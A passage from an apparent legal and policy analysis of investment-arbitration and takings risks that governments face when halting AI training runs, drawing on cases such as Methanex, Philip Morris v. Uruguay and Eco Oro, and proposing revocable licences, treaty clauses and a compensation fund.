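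The company in the hypothetical could not use this procedure against the United States, because it is American. A Korean or Singaporean fund that owned shares in it might be able to, because US trade agreements with both countries provide for arbitration. Britain, Germany and China have no comparable treaty with the United States. An American developer with a data centre in Poland could bring a claim against Poland. A company that restructures to gain a suitable nationality once a dispute is foreseeable risks having its claim dismissed. Philip Morris, the tobacco company, moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes, and a tribunal dismissed its claim in 2015 as an abuse of rights.

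No developer appears to have brought a takings or investment claim over a halted AI model, so the best guidance comes from bans on other products.

### Bans that survived arbitration

*Methanex v. United States* (2005) arose from California's ban on MTBE, a petrol additive that had leaked into drinking water. Methanex, a Canadian producer of methanol, which is used to make MTBE, claimed about $970 million under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The tribunal dismissed the whole claim and ordered Methanex to pay about $4 million in costs. It held that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not normally an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. California had relied on a university study that went through public hearings and peer review. A government could lose this defence by assuring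 a particular developer that its training run will be allowed to finish.

In *Chemtura v. Canada* (2010), an American company claimed roughly $80 million under NAFTA after Canada ended the use of lindane, a pesticide, on canola seed. Chemtura argued that Canada had reviewed the chemical in bad faith, to satisfy trade interests. The tribunal disagreed, pointing out that the review had an obvious and legitimate origin because a 1998 international protocol on persistent pollutants had called for a reassessment of lindane. It also found that Chemtura's Canadian subsidiary had lost too little for an expropriation, since lindane products made up only a small part of its sales. The tribunal ordered Chemtura to pay the costs of the arbitration and half of Canada's legal costs.

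Uruguay required health warnings on 80% of the front and back of cigarette packets and allowed only one variety of each brand. Philip Morris claimed about $22 million under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), the tribunal rejected the claim and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. It treated the World Health Organization's tobacco convention and its guidelines as evidence that the measures were reasonable, and held that a country with limited resources did not have to repeat the research behind them.

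A state that halted training because of an international finding could make the same argument. The finding would help show that the government had a real safety reason, not one invented to favour a local rival. But an official who halted more runs than the finding named would need separate evidence for the others. In the Uruguay case, one arbitrator, Gary Born, dissented over the rule on brand varieties, partly because the tobacco convention did not call for it.

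### Findings against regulating states

Colombia granted Eco Oro, a Canadian company, a concession to mine gold in the mountains of Santurbán and later banned mining in the high wetlands there, which supply drinking water. Eco Oro claimed $696 million under the trade agreement between Canada and Colombia. In *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021), most of the arbitrators accepted that the ban was a genuine environmental measure and not an expropriation. A different majority held that Colombia had still treated the company unfairly, because for years it had encouraged the project and failed to settle the boundaries of the protected area.

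The tribunal held that the agreement's exception for environmental measures let Colombia adopt the ban but did not excuse it from paying compensation, although Canada and Colombia both disagreed with that reading. In 2024 the tribunal awarded Eco Oro nothing, because the company had not proved its loss. A developer with detailed accounts for each day of training would probably find its loss easier to prove.

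Mexico had to pay compensation in *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003) for refusing to renew a Spanish company's permit for a hazardous waste site after local protests. The tribunal found that the company's breaches of the permit were minor and that the refusal was politically motivated. It awarded $5.5 million of the $52 million claimed. An AI regulator would run the same risk if it kept a halt in place after the model had passed new tests.

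### Reducing the bill

The safest course is to legislate before a training run begins. If every developer above a certain size needed a licence that lapsed when an international body found that training must stop, the law would speed up a halt and reduce the compensation the government might owe. In *McCutchen*, the Federal Circuit recalled that the Supreme Court had found no compensable property in court attachments of Iranian assets, because the regulations had made the underlying licences revocable at any time. A revocable training licence would likewise weaken both a takings claim and a claim based on legitimate expectations. The licensing agency must then treat comparable models alike, whoever owns them.

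Time limits on a halt also help reduce compensation, but an international finding may have to stay in force for years. The agency should retest the model at fixed intervals and publish its reasons for each renewal, so that a long halt stays based on current evidence. Short limits that let a dangerous run resume would save money but undermine the treaty's purpose.

The AI treaty should also state that no party owes compensation under any investment agreement for carrying out a finding in good faith. After *Eco Oro*, a general exception for safety measures would not be enough. The US trade agreement with Korea offers a model. If a government invokes that agreement's essential security exception in an arbitration, the tribunal must accept that the exception applies. The AI treaty's clause would bind only its parties, so investors from other countries could still bring claims. It also could not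 remove a developer's rights under the Fifth Amendment.

Congress could therefore add a compensation fund, financed by a levy on large training runs. If the fund paid for every halt, developers would have less reason to avoid dangerous runs, since the public or their competitors would bear part of the loss. The fund should pay only when a later review shows that the finding was wrong, and it should cover idle chips but not lost earnings. In the example, a mistaken 45-day halt would cost the fund $180 million. The developer could still sue for more, but an official deciding on day 40 would know that money was available to compensate the developer for an honest mistake.
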